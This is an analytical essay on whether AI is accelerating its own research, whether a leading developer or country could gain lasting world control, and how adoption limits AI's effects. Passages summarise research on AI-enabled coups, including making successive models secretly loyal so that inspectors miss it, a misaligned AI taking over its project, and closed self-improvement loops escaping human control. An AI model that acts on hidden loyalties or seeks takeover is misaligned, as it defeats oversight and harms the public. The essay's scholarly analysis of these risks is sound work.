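Suppose that AI triples research labour, and Anthropic responds by tripling research compute. The extra labour makes progress 1.83 times as fast, and the extra compute multiplies that by 1.64, so progress becomes three times as fast overall. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of this speed-up and compute 45%. Dividing METR's figure of 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, leaving 20% for the factors METR had already set aside.

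The argument also lowers Cotra's estimate. If compute stays on its old trend, tripling the speed of software progress takes nine times as much labour. If compute also rises to three times that trend, it takes only three times as much labour, before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find.

Tadepalli assumes that each extra unit of compute costs the same, but in practice Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives Tadepalli's answer that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of extra compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. It also quotes a researcher from METR's interviews who felt held back only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

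This shows only what a sensible company would have done, which may differ from what Anthropic did. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data note by Josh You for Epoch AI, puts the company's total compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But if spending grew fourfold every year, it was already growing that fast before the acceleration. It would explain a change of pace only if research began to get a larger share of the compute, and the public figures don't show whether it did.

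METR and Tadepalli could both be right about the past. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI made it useful, METR can reasonably credit AI with the compute's contribution as well as its own. The distinction matters more for the future, because AI can write code for more experiments almost immediately, but chips have to be manufactured. A feedback loop that needs ever more compute would therefore be slower, and limits on research compute would restrain it more.

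### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work for this estimate, and people supervised Claude's work.

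A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but it cannot alone explain a tenfold speed-up. If people still led the other 74% at their old speed, and Claude's share took up none of their time, total output would be only about 1.35 times its old level (1/0.74). Most of a tenfold gain would have to come from AI helping with the work that people still lead.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

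Such uneven results limit what agents can do alone. If a project needed one task of each kind, and success on one didn't affect the other, an agent would complete both only about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25). OpenAI also counts only tasks that researchers chose to give the agents, so the success rate depends partly on what researchers trust agents to do. The rate could fall as agents improve, if researchers start giving them harder work.

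### A doubling or a loop?

Six weeks before METR's assessment, Naam argued in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that AI helps to improve itself, but that this feedback loop is far too weak to cause runaway progress. He estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. In his view, keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also saw no signs that progress was accelerating.

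METR's findings count against that last point, but they don't refute the argument about the loop. If the returns to research are too low, the pace of progress can double when AI takes over a lot of the work and then stop increasing. If Naam's estimate meant an r of 0.2, far below the threshold of 1, each doubling of software efficiency would need 32 times as much research as the one before, while an AI workforce on the same chips would only have doubled. Naam still expected very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and he acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

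Cotra worries that the acceleration could compound, because faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. A naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project's revised forecast is a little more conservative, with a take-off of about 18 months if developers go at full speed.

The table compares three ways in which progress could continue, with each year's progress counted in years at the old pace.

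| | First year | Second year | Third year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump in capability | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A lasting doubling of the pace | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| A loop in which the pace doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

All three look the same after the first year, which is roughly the period METR measured. There is already some evidence against a single jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the public models alone are consistent with one step up at Anthropic's Mythos and no other change of pace. The newer unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. So the faster pace has probably lasted beyond one model, though this doesn't show that it is still rising.

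Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. This is consistent with a feedback loop but isn't evidence of one, and Anthropic redacted the details.

The most useful measurement would be the time Anthropic's best models take to gain each further ten points, say, on an index like AECI. If the speed of progress has doubled for good, each gain will take half as long as before and that time will then stay the same, whereas in a feedback loop it will keep shrinking with each generation of models. The measurement has to include unreleased models, dated from when staff began using them, because a company may keep its best models to itself. It also has to account for research compute, since the times could shrink just because Anthropic was adding chips faster. Evidence that AI helps researchers more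 each month would not be enough to show a loop, because by Cotra's reasoning that help has to keep growing even to hold progress at a steady double speed.

This test could take a long time. In the second year of the table, the loop is twice as fast as the lasting doubling, but the top of METR's confidence interval for the past year is also nearly twice the bottom, so even a full year of new data might only just distinguish the loop from the lasting doubling. A year is two-thirds of the take-off that the AI Futures Project expects.

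## Would the leading developer gain lasting control of the world?

The faster AI progresses, the more a lead of a few months matters. If progress became ten times faster, a rival three months behind the leader would be behind by as much progress as used to take 30 months, roughly the time between OpenAI's releases of GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022.

Some people conclude that the leading developer, or its government, could gain lasting control of the world. For that to happen, its lead in capability would have to become a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines as enough superiority, in technology or otherwise, to dominate the world. The leader would then have to use that advantage, and others would have to be unable to take control away later. The arithmetic about months is easy to accept, but the rest of the argument is much more open to dispute.

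### Does a lead survive the acceleration?

Bostrom compared the length of the take-off with the usual lag between rival technology projects, which he put at a few months to a few years. If a take-off lasts days, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else has started, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. The AI Futures Project expects a take-off of 18 months, which falls between these cases. A rival three months behind would be 15 months into its own take-off when the leader finished, so the outcome would depend on how much of the progress came in the last three months.

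Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, thought one project could win even in a slow take-off. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast, and puts the chance of a single project gaining such an advantage at 30% or more. The usual objection, which Robin Hanson made in the 2008 debate, is that innovations spread and no project can invent more than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replied that the leader doesn't have to, because every project can use the published discoveries but the leader also has the largest stock of secret ones, so it pulls further ahead of whoever is second.

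He later decided that this argument had a serious flaw, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone starts making discoveries ten times as fast, rivals can match what used to be three months' worth of secrets in nine days. He compared the projects to two cars that join a highway three seconds apart. If each accelerates with its own engine, they stay three seconds apart while the distance between them grows. If a strong wind behind both cars provides most of the acceleration, the distance grows only a little and the lead in seconds shrinks.

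The same reasoning applies to the three-month lag. Suppose both projects speed up tenfold, and the rival repeats the leader's own discoveries three months later but learns of published ones immediately. If s is the share of the speed-up that comes from the projects' own research, the gap is 3 × (1 + 9s) months of progress at the old pace.

| Share of the speed-up from the projects' own research | Gap, in progress at the old pace | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's present level |
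|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 months | 3 months |
| 50% | 16.5 months | 7 weeks |
| 10% | 5.7 months | 17 days |
| None | 3 months | 9 days |

The full 30 months therefore applies only if the whole speed-up comes from work that the rival has to repeat. An intelligence explosion inside one company could come close to this, because the company's AI would do the research. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a take-off lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage.

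Whether the leader gains lasting control depends heavily on how well it keeps its secrets. In 2019 Kokotajlo predicted that the leading AI companies would "go quiet". Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because the evidence could help other developers, which fits that prediction. But *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises American policy for assuming that a temporary lead in speed will become permanent. Because computing has become much more efficient, followers need less and less hardware to reproduce what the leader did.

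Small disclosures can also help rivals copy a model. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to copy just by announcing it with a chart of how its performance rose with computing time. Rivals can also buy access to a model and train their own on its answers, a method called distillation.

The quickest way for a rival to catch up is to steal the leader's model. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) refers to a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest protects a developer from a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three. Kokotajlo pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. This is only modestly reassuring, because the Soviets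 still had to produce plutonium, whereas a stolen model works as soon as the thief has enough chips to run it. Improving the model quickly would take many more chips, and China has fewer than the United States.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expected leaks to fall sharply once AI replaced a company's staff, since no humans would then know the secrets. The commenter also thought a company further into an intelligence explosion would be much harder to hack. That may be true late in a take-off, but a rival that steals the model early would begin its own intelligence explosion from nearly the same point.

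### How large are the leads now?

Leads among the models that companies have announced are short. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index on 28 October 2026, when only selected users had access to it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it took first place after Gemini 4 Carbon had led for less than two weeks. The firm's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) then ranked Google's next model third, behind Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if AI is now improving twice as fast as before, a two-week lead equals only about a month of progress at the old pace.

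Release dates are only a rough guide to who is ahead, because a company can finish a model long before announcing it. According to Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Either company could be well ahead without any index showing it, or the two could be level. Outsiders can't tell, and METR's assessment doesn't settle it because it covered unreleased models from only one company.

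The best models that anyone can download are mostly Chinese and some months behind the public frontier. They limit how far everyone else can fall behind the leading developer, but the gap grows when companies hold models back. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open models take another four months to match it, the rest of the world is seven months behind the company. If progress were ten times faster, those seven months would equal nearly six years of progress at the old pace.

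Public evidence therefore suggests that no company's current lead is large enough for it to dominate the others. The three leading companies are further ahead of everyone else than they are of each other, and a fast take-off could widen that gap greatly without any of the three gaining a large lead over the other two.

### Would a few years of progress be enough to win a war?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his claim that the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents".

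Kokotajlo tried to estimate the necessary lead from history. He rated countries on the scale used for chess players, where a 400-point advantage means about a 90% chance of winning. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He concluded that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 times as fast, the necessary lead would shrink to three years, and if it were 100 times as fast, to about four months. By the same reasoning, a three-month lead would be enough only if the world were changing 120 times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution.

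The German army of 1939 already had its tanks and aircraft, while an AI company with a similar lead might have only the designs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view of Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Progress in robotics has been comparatively slow, so mass production could take much longer than the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that any one level of AI beats everything below it. For example, AI at level 30 might defeat a country whose AI is at level 15 but not one whose AI is at level 29.

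Nuclear weapons make it even harder to take control by force. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that an attacker has a decisive advantage only if the expected damage from retaliation is less than disastrous, which requires meeting several demanding technical conditions at once. If a country had 600 warheads and an attacker disabled 95% of them, 30 would remain. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that a state can protect its nuclear command systems from hackers by isolating them from outside networks. Even an early superintelligence might not be able to find and disable every weapon before its opponent noticed.

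A leader might do better with defences, such as a reliable way to shoot down missiles, but it would have to build those too, while rivals could see the work and still fire. A few months' lead in AI doesn't look like enough to defeat a nuclear power, unless AI also makes manufacturing dramatically faster. Cyberattacks, however, don't need factories. Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as their example of where a state could turn a modest lead into a decisive one.

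### Could one country simply outgrow the rest?

Forethought considers a route to dominance without any fighting. Economies that grow at the same percentage rate keep their relative sizes. But once AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more workers, which produce more output, so a larger economy might grow at a higher rate as well. Forethought uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

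where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k is a constant. The growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table applies this to two self-contained economies that begin with 60% and 40% of world output. T is the time at which the equation makes the larger one infinite, which no real economy would reach.

| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
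|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Half of T | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90% of T | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99% of T | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Countries that trade with one another grow as a single economy, so to outgrow the rest of the world, the leader has to start with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter, and the other countries could in principle outgrow it by trading among themselves. But Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought thinks a comparable rise could take the United States to around 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

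No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print chips. Forethought imagines that a sudden break might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, which would leave their shares of world output unchanged. The damage might not be so even, since the country that stopped trading might lose the most important suppliers. A gradual separation seems more plausible, and a country growing very fast would soon recover the lost output.

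Forethought takes copying more seriously, because other countries only have to imitate the technologies that the leader discovers. American AI would also be most valuable when combined with workers, machines and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. If an American AI shows a German factory how to build better robots, those robots are in Germany and can build the next generation there. The American government could forbid companies from selling AI services abroad, but American companies would lose enormous revenues. Forethought concludes that one country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. It is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

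A single company would have to grow much more to overtake the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, the company has $1 trillion of physical capital and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year for the period just after AI can do all human work, and at that rate the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Forethought later judged the scenario somewhat more plausible, because a company that had been through a software explosion would have far better AI to design its robots. The company would still need its government not to intervene while it built an industrial base larger than the country's own.

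### Could other states stop the leader?

Rival states might act before the leader had finished. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the expected standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state believes that a rival's superintelligence would threaten its survival, it has a strong reason to sabotage the project, and the rival holds back because it knows this.

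Delaney breaks the argument into three claims, using China as the state that falls behind.

| Claim | Delaney's probability, if the claims above it hold |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

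Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. The other 75% includes cases where China has kept up or can steal the model, so it isn't alarmed and nobody gains a decisive advantage. The 75% is therefore not the probability that an American developer takes control.

The attacks could begin with hacking and covert damage to data centres, then escalate to missile strikes or even a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the country. Today's data centres are few, large and hard to hide. But there is no clear point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, and the leader could expand it gradually. Replying to Hendrycks's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) maintain that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

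Sabotage is most plausible if take-off lasts months to years, which is the length most recent forecasters expect. Delaney thinks a take-off of this length would probably leave time to notice and respond. A take-off of a few days could be over before China understood what had happened, and one of many years might never produce a dangerous lead. The possibility of sabotage makes American dominance less likely and a war more likely.

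China's fears matter even if they are mistaken. *Demonstrating Restraint* uses the term "trampling" for the possibility that a state would use a decisive advantage to end another country's existence as a state. A government that fears this might attack a project that would never have given its owner such an advantage.

### Taking over one country first

Foreign sabotage does little to stop a company from overtaking its domestic competitors, or a small group from taking over the leading company's home country. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI would make such a takeover much easier, even in established democracies.

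Dictators have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign and workers can strike. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed one person, people's refusal to cooperate would no longer matter. A head of state could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders.

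An AI system's loyalty could also be secret. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of the researchers with obedient AI. The head could order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her, and that generation could do the same to its successors. If an army later bought AI from the company, its inspectors would be looking for a flaw introduced several generations earlier by someone with better AI than theirs.

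A group might need neither of these if it had sole use of the best AI for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. It wouldn't have to control a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. Companies now keep some strong models to themselves, and the number of people with access to those models matters at least as much as which company is ahead.

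These routes require AI well beyond what existed when Forethought wrote in April 2025, and both obedient armies and secret loyalties also require governments to put AI in charge of important institutions. It would currently be hard to give a major model a secret loyalty, because many people work on each model and could notice. That protection weakens as AI takes over the research. Anthropic estimates that people still led about three-quarters of its research in August 2026.

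Forethought suggests that armies should buy AI from several independent suppliers, and that no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also suggests that independent groups should audit models for hidden loyalties, and that companies should give several outside parties access to their strongest systems. Wider access spreads power, but it also gives more people a chance to misuse or steal the models.

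A coup in the leading country could remove the main obstacle to outgrowing the world, which is that an elected government would struggle to stop its own companies from selling abroad. A ruler who controlled the economy through obedient AI could ban those sales by decree. A coup followed by outgrowing the world seems to deserve more attention than a direct attack on every other country, because the conspirators would at first need a large lead only over their own government and could build their lead over foreign ones afterwards.

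The leading developer might lose control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that a developer has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and that control is most likely to fail when progress is fastest. In 2019, Kokotajlo worried mainly that a misaligned AI inside the leading project would take over and that its human owners would lose power too.

### Would the winner use its advantage?

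The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, people at the time seriously discussed using that monopoly to create an unchallengeable world government, but the United States never tried. The case is an imperfect test because the country had few bombs at first and might not have won a war quickly, but it shows that a government can lose a large military lead without having used it to take over.

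Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, with which a state is nearly certain to win, from an overwhelming one, with which it can win while losing almost nothing. A state with only a decisive advantage might prefer to keep trading with its rivals, especially if a few of their warheads might get through. Bostrom thought an AI would be less inclined to hold back than a human government, because governments face internal disagreement, moral scruples and uncertainty about their own strength, while an AI with a single aim might face none of these.

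Restraint also has to last. A country that declines to use its lead this year may have a different government in five years, and its rivals can't rely on promises that nobody could enforce. Kokotajlo hoped that a responsible project would use its lead in a limited way, for example to help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. If that ban worked everywhere and nobody could overturn it, the result would be close to a singleton.

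### A singleton by agreement

States could also create a singleton deliberately before anyone had developed the technology. Bostrom thought one formed in advance might share the benefits more fairly than one imposed by whoever got the technology first. He also thought a singleton could form without a treaty if all sufficiently advanced societies came to hold the same values.

Writers often present the case for a race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine, each state gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then better whatever the other state does. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a decisive advantage is doubtful, and the payoff for a joint race to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe. A state that expects its rival to hold back now gains nothing by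 racing, but one that expects its rival to race should still race. The exact numbers mean little, but because racing alone no longer beats mutual restraint, the main problem is whether the states trust each other to hold back.

Inspections could help provide that trust. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo discussed the proposal in *AI 2040* for the United States and China to be extremely open with each other about AI research. Each country could still leave the agreement and destroy the other's newer hardware, so the agreement would not be a singleton. It would become one if the two countries set up a common enforcement agency that neither could resist, which is roughly how the merged AI in *AI 2027* takes over. A treaty meant to prevent one country's domination could therefore create a single point of failure.

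### Could a singleton correct its own mistakes?

Bostrom thought a singleton could end arms races and prevent a rush to claim space. In a model of Hanson's, such a rush uses up much of what the competitors are fighting over. Bostrom also worried that unrestrained competition might gradually favour ways of life that nobody would choose, and thought a singleton could change the rules of that competition.

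The drawback of a singleton is that nothing outside it could correct it. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan examined why totalitarian governments had not lasted. One reason was that leaders such as Stalin and Mao died and less committed ones replaced them. Another was that people could compare their lives with those in freer and richer countries. A totalitarian world government would have no such neighbours, and Caplan feared that new technology could help it watch its subjects and keep reformers from reaching the top. He estimated a 5% chance that such a government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

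Advanced AI could remove the problem of succession. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could preserve an institution's aims exactly, by storing many copies and comparing them to detect any change. AI systems could then pursue those aims for millions of years or longer, unless a natural disaster or an outside power stopped them. The method works equally well for good and bad aims. Forethought makes a similar point about coup leaders, who could replace even their closest allies with AI, leaving nobody able to remove them.

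If a bad government has a 1% chance each year of being reformed or overthrown, there is an even chance that it will be gone within 69 years. If better surveillance and loyal AI cut the yearly chance to 0.01%, that period grows to about 6,900 years. Control can therefore be effectively permanent without being perfect, as long as every route to change becomes very unlikely and stays so.

Expansion into space could make a lead permanent even without oppression. Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output would normally lose its lead once it reached the limits of technology and others caught up. But if it had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, its rivals would have only a tenth of the energy even after matching its technology.

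A singleton could try to keep some of the error correction that competition used to provide. Bostrom suggested that a good one might maintain different societies within its borders, so that people could compare them and move between them. It could also test policies in one region before adopting them in others, and hold elections that change who is in charge. These measures would correct errors about means, such as a tax that causes shortages. Errors in the singleton's basic aims are harder to correct, because AI built to protect those aims would treat an attempt to revise them as a fault to repair. Before handing over power, the founders would have to make the aims open to revision and decide who may revise them.

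## Do testing and adoption in the wider world slow AI's effects?

A developer that wanted lasting control of the world would have to change things outside its own computers, such as weapons, factories and governments. Most of the benefits people hope for from AI also require changes outside computers. An AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but someone would still have to test whether the drug works, and doctors and patients would have to decide to use it. Critics of fast take-off have long argued that testing and adoption would slow AI's effects, however intelligent it became.

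### Can an AI think its way to a cure?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this criticism in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. He was answering a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns to design artificial proteins a few hours later, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later the proteins arrive by courier and assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced ones. Kelly thought not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

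Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He argued that nobody could discover how cells age by reading all the existing research, because it doesn't contain the necessary data. Someone has to run more experiments, and greater intelligence doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. A computer can simulate a cell quickly, but researchers then have to check the simulation against real cells.

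The part of the scenario in which thought replaces laboratory work now looks less far-fetched. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could accurately predict the shapes of many natural proteins without a new experiment for each one. But it had learned from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had worked out over about five decades. Thought can therefore replace a lot of laboratory work when people have already collected the right data, but they mostly haven't done so for ageing.

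Kelly's argument applies to how long each experiment takes. It applies less to how many experiments are needed, because better thinking can reduce that number. If a project needs ten experiments in a row and each takes six months, it lasts five years. Researchers who chose their experiments well enough to need only three would finish in 18 months. Even if they needed only one, the project would still take six months unless they found a faster kind of experiment. Kelly accepted that AI would speed up science and only denied that the results would be instant.

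Machines may also take over some of the experimenting. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, NVIDIA software that runs repeated experiments with physical robots, much as AI agents do with code. Clark calls it crude. A better version could run overnight and use many robots at once, though each physical movement would still take time.

### From invention to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extended the objection from science to the whole economy. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. They argue that after a new method such as the large language model is invented, companies still have to turn it into products and people have to adopt those products, which can mean changing how firms work and sometimes the law.

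Invention can be fast, but products improve through use. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. That took over two decades because companies could expand the driving only as far as safety allowed. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so the learning may have to happen separately in each industry or even each firm.

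Adoption takes longer still. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. The productivity gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. They had earlier examined about 50 kinds of software that predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Newer methods are harder to check. For example, the medical software company Epic made a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its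 inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly predicting a diagnosis that someone had already made.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that AI's effects would be slow even if progress in AI methods could be "arbitrarily sped up". If they are right, the returns to research effort matter much less than the previous arguments suggest.

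### Who adopts first?

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, but the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, sign a contract and train its staff, while a doctor who wants a second opinion can open a chatbot. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

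These figures show that people adopt AI quickly, but not that it changes much once they do. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan for gaps may give better care, but still sees about as many patients as before.

The AI Futures Project also argues that learning from the world need not be slow. Some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice, so the two decades it took to develop self-driving cars may show only that current AI learns inefficiently. Future AI might need far less data, and it could collect data from many places at once. ChatGPT alone, for example, has a few hundred million conversations a day.

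The comparison with teenagers is a little unfair, since they have already spent 16 years learning how the world moves. It also ignores the difference between learning to drive and proving that one drives safely. American roads have roughly one death for every 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving system would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% sure that it was safer than people. If each car drove 100,000 miles a year, 1,000 cars would need three years. Running the trials in parallel on 100,000 cars would cut this to 11 days, but only if society accepted the risk of having 100,000 unproven cars on the road at once.

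The reply's strongest point is that the important users in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know their own models better than anyone and start using them immediately. If AI's first big effect is to speed up AI research, it doesn't matter at that stage that hospitals take decades to change. The AI Futures Project accepts that industry has more barriers, because companies would have to build robots and refit factories, but it expects AI to help overcome them.

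Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity is also weaker than it seems. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but points out that gradual effects don't make AI a continuation of earlier technologies.

### What Narayanan changed in 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) calls the theory correct and useful unless or until there is a discontinuity. The AI as Normal Technology newsletter, which he writes with Kapoor, gives recursive self-improvement as one possible cause.

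Some readers took Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. Narayanan doesn't expect one soon. He objected that people can hand tasks to AI without automating the whole research process, and that automating the process wouldn't necessarily speed up progress. He expects people to keep doing the work that nobody can specify well enough to delegate. Even if AI did improve itself, he thinks the outside world would still limit what it could do.

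But he also thinks that a fully closed loop, in which AI develops its successors without people, could end human control, and he considers that loop a better target for regulation than the amount of compute a company uses. This is a significant concession, because in 2025 the theory was supposed to hold at any speed of AI research. If slow adoption were enough to keep AI's effects manageable, a closed loop inside a laboratory would not need special rules.

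### Much more code, a few more releases

Software is a good test of the objection because it needs no factories and programmers adopted AI early. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to a project) by 40%. The total gain was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

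The gains were smaller at stages closer to release. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where Demirer works, developers with AI started 50% more projects but made only 30% more releases. For interactive assistants, Quartz (2026) reports that lines of code written rose by 741%, code submitted for review by 65% and releases by 20%.

Releases may have become bigger. With 2.8 times as many commits and 1.3 times as many releases, each release contains about twice as many commits. But Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, with no rise in total use. This suggests that the extra code hasn't yet made much difference to users, though it doesn't prove the extra work was worthless, because people have limited time for apps and might be using better ones.

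Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of only 0.25 between AI and human effort, which corresponds to ρ = −3 in the CES formula given earlier for compute and labour. If AI and human effort had equal weights and human effort stayed fixed, even unlimited AI could raise output by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). The measured 30% is already about that much, so AI that only writes code faster would add almost nothing more. A bigger gain would require AI to take over some of the work people still do.

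Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, compare software engineering to a sandwich in which human work forms the two outer layers. People decide what to build, AI increasingly builds it, and people then check the result and take responsibility for it. Studies from before coding agents found that developers spent 9% to 61% of their time coding. If coding became instant and nothing else changed, they would get 1.1 to 2.6 times as much done.

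The main uncertainty is whether the outer layers stay human. Narayanan and Kapoor say that these layers resist automation because a team has to answer for what it delivers, and that better AI won't change this. But accountability is partly a choice, as they acknowledge when they call for laws and norms to maintain it, and a company under pressure could decide to check its work less.

AI companies also have less to deliver, because their research code only has to work for their own staff, not for customers. Anthropic's staff merge about eight times as much code as they used to, and METR thinks the company's models are improving about twice as fast. Progress there has also sped up much less than code output, but the gain is still far larger than 20% or 30%. Other things contributed to the doubling, so the comparison is only rough.

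### Mathematics needs no laboratory

Kelly chose his examples from biology and physics. Mathematics would support his argument poorly, because mathematicians can make a lot of progress by thinking. Patel reported that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, which required no physical experiments. An AI can try a line of argument, find the mistake and start again within minutes. A proof-checking program can then confirm the finished proof, which is valid whether or not anyone adopts the result.

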